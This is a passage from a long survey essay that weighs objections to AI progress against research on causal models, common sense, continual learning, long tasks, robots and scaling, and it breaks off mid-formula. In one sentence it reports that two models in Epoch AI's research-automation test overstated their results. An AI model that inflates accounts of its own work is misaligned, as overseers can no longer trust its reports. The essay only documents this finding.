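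Associations alone never determine the effects of every intervention. Every causal model has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention, so more observations or computing power can't establish which of the two is correct. If any variable in the original really depends on another, the counterpart can be a model in which a single hidden cause sets every variable, like the hidden coin.

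Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure exactly those patients who would otherwise have died and kill the rest. No trial can distinguish these cases, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

Associations can also point in the wrong direction. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and kills the others. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom have that resistance in this imaginary population.

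An observer who knows how the doctors decide can work out the drug's effect without an experiment. If blood pressure and chance are all that determine who gets it, the observer can use the formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

where z is a patient's blood pressure, and the sum covers both high and normal. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of the population, and all of these patients survive if they take the drug. Of the other 76.25%, only 1.64% survive if they take it. The survival rate if everyone took it would be 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164, which is the correct 25%.

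This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the observer knows something that the records don't contain. A learner that can only watch needs prior knowledge about causes, just as the doctor whose patient always ate sesame and peanuts together needed it about allergies. In this setting, the causal objection is a special case of the problem that data can leave out what a learner needs. But the theorem limits a learner only if it has nothing but passive observations and makes no assumptions about causes, and whether current AI systems are in that position is a separate question.

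### Blaming poor transfer on missing causes

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) extends Pearl's diagnosis to several of machine learning's problems. It gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. A statistical model could use this correlation successfully for years, but it would be wrong about the effect of importing storks. Similarly, a vision system that reliably recognizes an object may fail when the object appears against an unusual background.

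They also argue that causal structure reduces the amount of data a system needs. A system that represents each physical mechanism separately has to relearn only the mechanisms that change. A robot that moves from carpet to ice, for example, would need new data about friction but none about gravity.

Some failures under distribution shift have simpler remedies than learning what causes what. For example, training an image classifier on blurred copies of its pictures helps it cope with blur. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge this kind of progress but report an argument that it may not be enough. So a failure to handle one particular shift is not a special case of the causal objection. The stronger claim is about systems that can handle a wide range of shifts.

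### What an agent must know in order to adapt

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this stronger claim. To see how the proof works, imagine two lights, X and Y, and a gambler who can't see either but bets on whether Y is on. Before each bet, someone announces a plan to force X on with probability q, and otherwise to force Y off. If p is the probability that Y is on when someone forces X on, then the chance that Y is on is q × p, and a perfect gambler bets that Y is on whenever this exceeds 0.5.

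If the gambler starts betting on Y at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If X always switches Y on, the gambler starts betting at q = 0.5. If a hidden coin controls both lights, q × p never exceeds 0.5. So the pattern of bets reveals the effect of forcing X on, even if the gambler never thinks about causes.

Richens and Everitt show that this works in general. For almost all decision problems of the type they study, the agent's best decisions under every such plan determine the complete causal model of whatever affects the outcome. Decisions that are nearly the best determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's errors shrink in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out good decisions after any change of this kind.

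For these changes, Marcus and Pearl are describing the same problem, because a system must learn a causal model to generalise across all of them, and that model contains the information it needs to do so.

The theorem makes two demanding assumptions: the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and its decision can't affect its surroundings. The second assumption holds for a doctor who sorts patients by risk, but not for one who treats them. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to work without it. They also assume that the agent knows what has changed, which makes adapting easier, so an agent that has to find this out needs at least as much causal knowledge.

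Some shifts fall outside the theorem because they don't consist of changing a variable. The SCAN networks, for example, failed on longer commands, but not because they had confused cause with correlation. The theorem also doesn't imply that human-level AI needs a complete causal model, since people don't adapt well to every change. Economists, for instance, often disagree about what a new tax will do.

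The result strongly supports the causal objection's premise that human-level intelligence requires causal knowledge, at least of an approximate kind. It doesn't support the other premise, that current methods can't produce such knowledge. The theorem implies that a trained network that adapts well enough has learned a causal model, whether or not its designers intended it to.

### New goals instead of new surroundings

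An agent might also face new goals in a familiar environment. Brooks argued in 1991 that agents could behave intelligently without an internal model, by responding directly to the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must have such a model if it reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals that take many steps.

Their proof relies on choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot is about to throw a ball 50 times, and has to choose between trying to score at most k baskets and trying to score more than k, without changing how it throws. A competent robot chooses whichever is likelier, so the value of k at which it changes its mind shows roughly how often its throws go in. Repeating this for other actions and situations gives a world model, which contains the probability P of each result of each action. The error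 in each estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one. If an action works half the time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for an agent that can handle 51 steps and at most 0.033 for one that can handle 501.

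Agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action do not need a world model in this sense, because they can choose the best action without estimating how likely it is to work.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The original theorem also requires the agent to be competent at every goal of a given length, but Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from simulated agents that failed completely at some goals.

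Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new surroundings. An agent may be able to predict that two lights will come on after it presses a button without knowing whether one light switches on the other. It needs to know this only if someone rewires the lights. Both theorems show that the agent's behavior contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent consults such a model when it acts.

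### Learning from other people's experiments

The strongest reply to Pearl is that a machine can learn from passive data that describes interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them. Scientific papers, repair guides and accounts of how programmers fixed bugs are common on the internet, and they often report what people did, what happened and why.

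Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a network that learned only by imitating an expert. The expert faced systems of five variables, A to E, with unknown causal links. It changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. In every training example, D had no effect on E. The researchers then gave the network new systems in which E depended mainly on D or on a chain of causes running through D. The network experimented, discovered the connection and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were much closer to the best strategy than to strategies based on correlations.

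They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. The model had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After four worked examples that covered only two of these properties, it could work out when the third determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

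These systems were small, and the network learned from a perfect expert. Real records are messier. If doctors give a drug to the patients most likely to recover, training on more case reports won't remove the bias. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to work better. But their experiments refute the argument that a system can never reason about interventions because it was trained passively.

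Current methods aren't entirely passive. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning as an example of learning at the level of intervention, because the learner acts and observes the results. Developers of the leading 2026 models use reinforcement learning heavily, and the models can also run code and experiments while they work.

### How well current models find causes

Tests of causal reasoning have been less informative than their scores suggest. CLadder, a popular test from 2023, generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels, and recent reasoning models answer over 90% of them correctly. But *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the questions give away the answer. When a question asks whether an action would make a result more likely, comparing the first two probabilities in the text is often enough to answer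 it. A random forest, a simple statistical method that has no representation of causes, scored 87% after training on superficial features of the questions.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the description of the causal structure, which is needed to derive the answer properly. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that did well on CLadder were no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar test. The models most likely saw CLadder questions in training and learned the shortcuts.

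This weakens other results that rely on the same test. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-weight model trained on one set of causal questions also improved on several others, including CLadder. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) finds that more capable models lose less accuracy on harder causal questions, but only three models were evaluated on both of its tests.

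Letting a model do its own experiments gives better evidence. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models simulated systems whose variables had meaningless names, so the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Each model had to find the variables that directly affected an outcome, using limited observations and experiments.

The hard part was designing the experiments. Suppose A affects B, and B affects the outcome. Changing A will change the outcome, which makes A look like a direct cause unless the experimenter holds B fixed. When Liu and colleagues supplied data from properly controlled experiments, a mid-range model found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of poorly controlled data, it found them in 9. Of the errors the researchers could explain in systems with simple linear effects, they traced 94.4% to experimental design.

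A budget 125 times larger raised the success rate in the linear systems from 17% to 78%. Even then, the models ran a properly controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts, so most of the improvement came from testing more variables. A five-step procedure got three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never tried unprompted, but they still did worse than stronger models.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in that models often stopped investigating too early. They did better when made to check whether their conclusions fit all the evidence. Dedicated software can outperform language models. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared methods on a score that rewards finding causal links and penalizes false ones. A standard statistical algorithm, with a simple rule for choosing experiments, scored 42.7%. Claude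 Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below random guessing. Deb and colleagues present these results as a check on the test, which still needs calibration. Stronger models have since appeared.

These weaknesses look like poor scientific method rather than an inability to go beyond association. The models intervene and draw correct conclusions from well-designed experiments, but they often choose bad experiments, as many people would. Comparing them with untrained people and with scientists would show whether they fall short of human level.

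### Learning by building models

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, makes the broader argument that people learn by building models that explain what they observe, while neural networks mostly learn to recognize patterns. In the paper's account, model building has three ingredients: causality, compositionality and learning-to-learn, which means using earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

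A program that Lake and others published in 2015 combined all three. It could learn a new handwritten character from one example by working out which pen strokes had produced it. The strokes cause the image, they are parts that can recur in other characters, and the program had learned from other alphabets which strokes are common. It recognized new characters about as well as people did, although its designers had built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes.

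The 2016 paper contrasts this with DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned Atari games. In *Frostbite*, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DQN played for about 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional games tester managed after two hours of practice. People can also take up a new goal immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score, while DQN would have had to train again.

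The three objections are special cases of an objection about model building, because a system that built models in this sense would have all three abilities. But each ability can exist without the others. The network that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 to recombine nonsense words learned from earlier tasks how to combine new parts, but those tasks involved no causes. Progress on one ability might therefore not improve the others.

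The evidence from games has changed most since 2016. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, including the rules it wrote down for each game, is close to what Lake and colleagues said was missing, except that the model was pretrained on a vast amount of data.

### What common sense includes

Common sense is a collection of abilities, and the objection that machines lack it combines at least three separate ones:

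- *Physical:* knowing that ice melts in a hot pan, or that a large trophy won't fit in a small suitcase.
- *Social:* knowing what people are likely to want, believe and feel.
- *Background knowledge:* knowing ordinary facts, such as that city councils issue permits and crocodiles have short legs.

The best-known test of common sense is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. It consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," and the test-taker has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque hoped that changing only one word would prevent machines from succeeding by word statistics alone.

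In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% right, where guessing would get about half. By 2019, language models trained on similar problems scored above 90%, without a physics simulator or a database of everyday facts. Levesque's collaborators Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, writing with Marcus and others, conceded that AI had beaten the test but denied that the models had common sense.

Later tests tried to remove the shortcuts. WinoGrande, from 2019, collected about 44,000 similar problems and filtered out many that could be solved by word associations. People got 94%, compared with 79% for the best system at the time and 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. SimpleBench, from 2024, adds distractions. One question describes someone putting ice cubes into a pan at various times while frying an egg, and asks how many whole cubes remain. The numbers are a distraction because the ice would melt. Nine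 people averaged 84%, while the best model at first got 42%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76% about a year later.

Every model tested on SimpleBench could have explained that ice melts. The difficulty was noticing that this fact mattered more than the numbers in the question. Judging relevance is therefore a fourth part of common sense, which a system can lack even if it has the other three.

The parts of common sense also develop unevenly. Elements of World Knowledge, a 2024 test of 20 open language models, found that the models did best on social interactions and social properties and worst on physical and spatial relations. Failures can also be misleading, as with the transparent popcorn bag, where poor physical knowledge looked like poor social understanding.

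Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only simulate common sense, because they reproduce patterns from text by people who did reason and don't check whether their explanations are true. They accept that the models choose the best explanation of a short story almost as well as people do. If the complaint that models only simulate common sense would remain even after their answers became as reliable as a person's, then by Turing's test for disguised objections it is not about performance. The complaint about checking is about performance, but Floridi and colleagues exempt models that use other systems to check their answers, as many now do.

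Each part of common sense reduces to a different problem. Background knowledge comes mostly from reading enough and hardly needs a causal model. Physical common sense needs one because it includes predicting what will happen if someone tilts a full glass or pulls the bottom book out of a pile. Text seldom records the forces involved, as with picking up an egg.

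## Learning continually, acting and planning

People learn how hard to grip an egg by picking eggs up, and they remember what they learned. Several objections that became prominent after 2019 concern this kind of learning. Critics say that AI models don't retain what they learn in use, learn mostly from records instead of from acting, lose track of long tasks, and lag in the physical world. These four weaknesses are easy to mistake for one problem because a long real-world job can expose them all at once.

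### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce a podcast. The models did many of the tasks passably but never got better at them, whereas a human assistant who started out no better would learn from mistakes and pick up what the audience likes. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then writing down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying, which wouldn't teach anyone to play however good the notes were.

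*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that AI developers pay companies to build environments where models practice using a web browser or a spreadsheet. It argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't. But practice could be worthwhile even for a model that learns on the job, because it benefits every copy of the model, as pretraining does. Employers like to hire trained accountants for a similar reason, although accountants can learn at work.

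Patel does not consider the problem permanent. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicted that some developer would make real progress on it in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

### Why networks forget

The obvious solution is to keep training a network while people use it, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new erases what the network learned earlier. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one.

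A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. Its output is ax + by, and it has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 1, using the weights a = b = 0.5. It then has to learn that (1, 0) should give 0. Because y is 0 in the new example, gradient descent changes only a, and lowers it to 0. The network now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights a = 0 and b = 1 would have given the right answer to both, but the network forgot the old example because the new training never measured its error on it.

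Learning faster doesn't help. With a large enough adjustment, this network learns the new answer from a single example and damages the old one just as quickly. Improving data efficiency could therefore make forgetting worse.

Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training. In the example above, alternating between the two inputs leads to the weights that solve both. But the developer has to keep the old data and use computing power to train on it again each time. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another method, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This protects old skills but leaves less freedom to learn new ones.

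Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Resetting a few little-used units as training went on kept the networks able to learn.

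### Weights, context and notes

A model can also learn without changing its weights. In-context learning uses the text in front of the model, such as a correction the user made ten minutes ago. It works immediately and doesn't damage old skills, but the space is limited. When it fills up, the software usually condenses the earlier text into a summary, which loses details. A model can also keep written notes, which last as long as anyone keeps the file and can be passed to other copies of the model. Notes help only if the model writes down the right things and consults them later, and they can't capture a skill that nobody can fully put into words, such as playing the saxophone.

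The best-known case of amnesia shows that a person can lose one of these kinds of memory and keep others. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both sides of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterward, Molaison could follow a conversation and keep a number in mind by repeating it, but he soon forgot that the conversation had taken place. Yet over several days of practice, he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, even though he didn't remember having done it before.

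In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues proposed that a healthy brain avoids catastrophic forgetting because the hippocampus stores new events quickly and replays them to the rest of the brain, which learns slowly by mixing them with older memories. Replaying old examples to a neural network imitates this process.

Molaison's case also suggests that continual learning and data efficiency are separate problems. A person with this kind of amnesia can understand a new rule after one explanation and use it for the next few minutes, but won't retain it. A spam filter that simply counts words has the opposite problem. It can update itself for years without losing its earlier counts, but it needs thousands of messages to become accurate.

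To learn on the job, an AI system must both retain what it learns and learn from few examples. Suppose an assistant prepares a company's accounts once a month and needs 1,000 examples to learn the company's habits. At one example a month, this would take about 83 years, even if the assistant forgot nothing.

### Ten plays of a board game

In a talk hosted by Snorkel AI (2026), Parth Asawa said the test for continual learning is whether any of the first nine problems helped a model with the tenth. The research group Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the opening part of the game ten times and tries to complete as many of 21 objectives as possible. Only the better of its last two plays counts. Each play fills the model's context several times, so lessons from one play can reach the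 next only through summaries and notes.

The first results were poor. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* found that scores stayed flat over 10 or 30 plays. Newer models did somewhat better than the previous year's, but only because they started out better. They kept making the same tactical mistakes. Damage uses up a player's cards, and a day ends when the cards run out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of damage per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Giving the models an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so bad notes can't have been their only problem.

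The expert in that comparison was one person recalling a recent game. Epoch AI then recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game through its staff's personal and professional networks. Two dropped out early, and the others played under conditions close to the models' and were paid $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores.

Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had also used it, but Epoch AI banned the card so that a single trick wouldn't decide the result. Even without the card, leading models now score above the median person on average.

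Epoch AI tests whether a model learns from practice by comparing its score after ten plays with its score when it gets only two, because a high score alone doesn't show learning. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten plays than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained between two and three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* then reported large gains for Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

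The human comparison is rougher than Ou's title suggests. People can't start again with no memory of the game, so Epoch AI compared their last two plays with their first two. The players knew that the early plays didn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger. But some had played the game before, which left them less to learn.

These gains are strong evidence against the view that a model must change its weights to learn from experience, at least for a game that a person could practise in a week. On other tasks, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which tests models over long periods in unfamiliar environments, found that learning speed had doubled about every three months across generations of models. Neither test shows whether notes would still be enough after a year in a job.

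### Learning from records or from acting

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system trained on human records will struggle to go beyond human knowledge. In their example, a machine trained to imitate people from 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events by spirits, and no amount of text from that time would have corrected it. Finding a better theory, they say, requires making predictions, acting and seeing what happens.

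Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over long periods, act in the world as well as in conversation, and receive rewards from real results. At present, a person may rate a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton would rather have the agent learn from whether people enjoyed the cake. Their example of success is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

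Silver and Sutton are optimistic about AI, although critics of language models often cite them. They expect reinforcement learning, a method much older than 2019, to overcome the limits of human data. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues this approach. Sutton was more critical of language models in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that they learn what a person would say instead of what will happen, and that they are a poor foundation for learning from experience.

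A calculation counts against the last point. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. An agent choosing at random succeeds once in 10^20 attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. If pretraining raises its chance of choosing correctly each time to one half, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, which is feasible on a computer. Records can therefore give an agent enough competence to start learning by acting, as they did for AlphaProof.

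The objection is now much weaker for tasks whose results computers can check, because developers already train their models heavily on them. It is stronger for tasks like baking, where trials are too slow or expensive for an agent to make a million attempts, as it can with proofs.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks the missing experience is mostly sensory. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model.

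The comparison exaggerates how much children learn from sight. One moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next, and children who are born blind still grow up to be intelligent. If sensory data is essential, a fairly small amount of it must be enough.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes a system that learns a world model mainly by observation. Given a video, it predicts a simplified description of what comes next, which can leave out details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To act, it predicts the results of several sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose result is closest to its goal. LeCun has founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to develop such systems.

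LeCun and others tested part of this plan in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. The network then controlled an arm in two labs that weren't in its training data. It picked up an object and put it down elsewhere, succeeding on 80% of attempts with a cup and 65% with a box. This is good evidence that learning from video can reduce how much a robot needs to learn by acting. But the researchers broke the task into stages by giving the network a picture of each intermediate goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about planning long tasks.

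### Whether errors must compound

LeCun also argues that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because they produce their answers one token at a time. If each step has a probability e of going irretrievably wrong, a sequence of n steps avoids such an error with probability (1 − e)^n. With 99% reliability per step, the chance of success is 37% over 100 steps and 0.7% over 500. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the argument and attributes incoherence in long interactions to compounding errors.

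The calculation assumes that nobody ever corrects a mistake. Suppose instead that the system checks every step, catches a share c of its mistakes and tries those steps again. The chance that a step ends in an uncaught mistake is then

u = e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

and the chance of overall success is (1 − u)^n. The table keeps e at 1%.

| Share of mistakes caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
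|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |
| 95% | 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

With a good checker, the chance of success still declines exponentially as tasks get longer, but much more slowly. If the system can also recover from a mistake later, the decline may stop. For example, suppose a driver has a 1% chance each second of drifting off course and, once off course, a 20% chance each second of steering back. The chance that the driver is on course levels off at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the journey.

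Alaswad and colleagues see this kind of correction as the main advantage of world models, because a system that predicts what should happen can notice when its prediction is wrong. They tested the idea on a new game. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on a simulation of the game won about 79% of the time, while language models that read descriptions of it won 11%. But these agents had practised the game and had direct access to its exact state, so the comparison doesn't show that language models can't keep track of a game themselves.

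Language models can correct errors too, for instance by running code they have written and reading the error message. LeCun's argument still applies where mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo, such as dropping an egg or sending an email that someone has already read.

### Tasks that take a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its "50% time horizon", the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

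If uncaught errors occur at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles the horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR put the horizon on software tasks at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If the horizon rose from 5 to 40 hours, the rate of uncaught errors would have fallen eightfold. So even if errors do compound as LeCun says, the error rate of language models is not fixed.

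The human baseline gets less reliable as the tasks get longer. METR timed people on many of the shorter tasks but often had to guess how long the longest would take. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. The figures reliably show that the horizon is growing rapidly, but not exactly how long it is.

Models did worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In both cases, answers can't be checked quickly, which makes reinforcement learning difficult and leaves the model with little to help it correct its mistakes.

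Research poses the same difficulty over a longer period. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

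These models could run experiments and measure the results, so lack of feedback doesn't fully explain the failure. The human baseline was also very demanding, because it was a method that had already succeeded. A typical researcher given the same task might well have failed to match it. The test shows that these models could not replace the method's inventors, a higher standard than matching ordinary human performance.

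Everyday office work is a fairer comparison. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that they could "not yet" do its staff's jobs, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. In a later round that included two of the strongest public models, none met the standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

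### Robots

Robots have fewer records to learn from, since even videos of people at work don't capture the forces in their fingers. A robot also has to practise in real time, and some of its mistakes break things.

*π\*0.6* (2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. A second network estimated whether each action had brought the task closer to completion, and training favored the actions that had. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robots' hourly output and roughly halved their failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The work supports Silver and Sutton's view that acting teaches things that demonstrations don't. However, the model wasn't learning continuously, because engineers retrained it between rounds of practice.

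These results date from November 2025 and those for V-JEPA 2 from June 2025, so neither shows what the best robots could do by late 2026. Both compare performance with other robot systems or training methods, not with people. A healthy adult would move a cup successfully nearly every time, so an 80% success rate is clearly below human reliability.

### Which problems share a cause

When a model's context fills up, useful information disappears. This is one reason models both fail to retain lessons and lose track of long tasks. It is also why GPT-6 Astra did so much better at ARC Prize's games when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

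However, more space doesn't fully solve the problem. When Epoch AI let models keep more text in the board game before condensing it, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points higher, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points lower. A model needs to have the information available, but it also has to use it well. It can also remember everything and still fail a long task because it didn't notice a mistake.

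The shortage of experience from acting also contributes to both the weakness of robots and Silver and Sutton's complaint, but either problem can occur without the other. A program that learns Go entirely by playing doesn't need records of human games but can't pick up a stone, and a robot could become skilled at one factory job by copying thousands of demonstrations. More practice wouldn't cure forgetting either, since practice on new tasks causes it.

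Good feedback would help with all four problems, because a system can use it to correct errors, learn from them and record the lessons. But feedback alone isn't enough, since models playing the board game in July 2026 had a concrete score to improve and still gained nothing from practice.

Failure at a long job therefore doesn't show which weakness caused it. Researchers could find out by repeating the job with one kind of help at a time, such as a complete record of earlier work, a person who points out mistakes, or extra practice on similar jobs. If each kind of help led to success on a different set of tasks, the weaknesses would be largely separate, even though they can all appear in the same job.

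## Scale as a remedy for every objection

Perhaps bigger networks, more training data and more computing power would overcome all four weaknesses, and the older objections too. On this view, current systems lack causal models, common sense and the rest only because nobody has yet trained a large enough network on enough data.

### Sutton, Branwen and Christiano

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes the historical argument that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computing power won "by a large margin". Researchers tended to work as if their computing power would stay the same, so they wrote human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but computing kept getting cheaper, and general methods that could use the extra power overtook these programs. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs that imitated how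 grandmasters think.

Sutton also argues, in a passage quoted in a reader's notes titled *The bitter lesson of AI research*, that designers should not build in ideas about space, objects or symmetry, only general methods that can discover such things. This is almost the opposite of Marcus's list of things to make innate. But Sutton's history doesn't show which general method will succeed, and he later doubted that language models were the right one.

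Branwen (2020), in *The scaling hypothesis*, responded to GPT-3 by explaining why scale might produce new abilities. A small network reduces its prediction error by memorizing and picking up superficial patterns, because those are the easiest gains. A larger network with more varied text uses up those gains, and then it can improve only by learning about the things the text describes. For example, given the text "The cook left an ice cube in the hot pan and came back to find only...", a network that has learned which words tend to occur together might continue with "ice", but one that has also learned that ice melts will predict "water".

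In the essay *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the more cautious claim that developers might reach human-level AI without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano thought a large neural network might reproduce people's quick judgments, and that reinforcement learning and simple additions such as memory might supply the rest. The 2019 objections deny this possibility. But this approach would combine known methods as well as scale them up, so Christiano could be right even if scale alone is not enough.

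Even if scale fixed every problem on the list, that would not show that the problems share a cause. Some of them have gone away without any increase in scale. The BabyLM networks learned much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, and Lake and Baroni's 2023 network learned to recombine nonsense words because they changed its training tasks. Small scale cannot have been the only cause of those failures.

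### What a scaling law predicts

Nobody can refute the claim that more scale will fix a problem unless someone specifies how much more. Scaling laws make the claim more precise by predicting a network's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The network receives the first three words, and the calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a text.

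Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and, in 2022, fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

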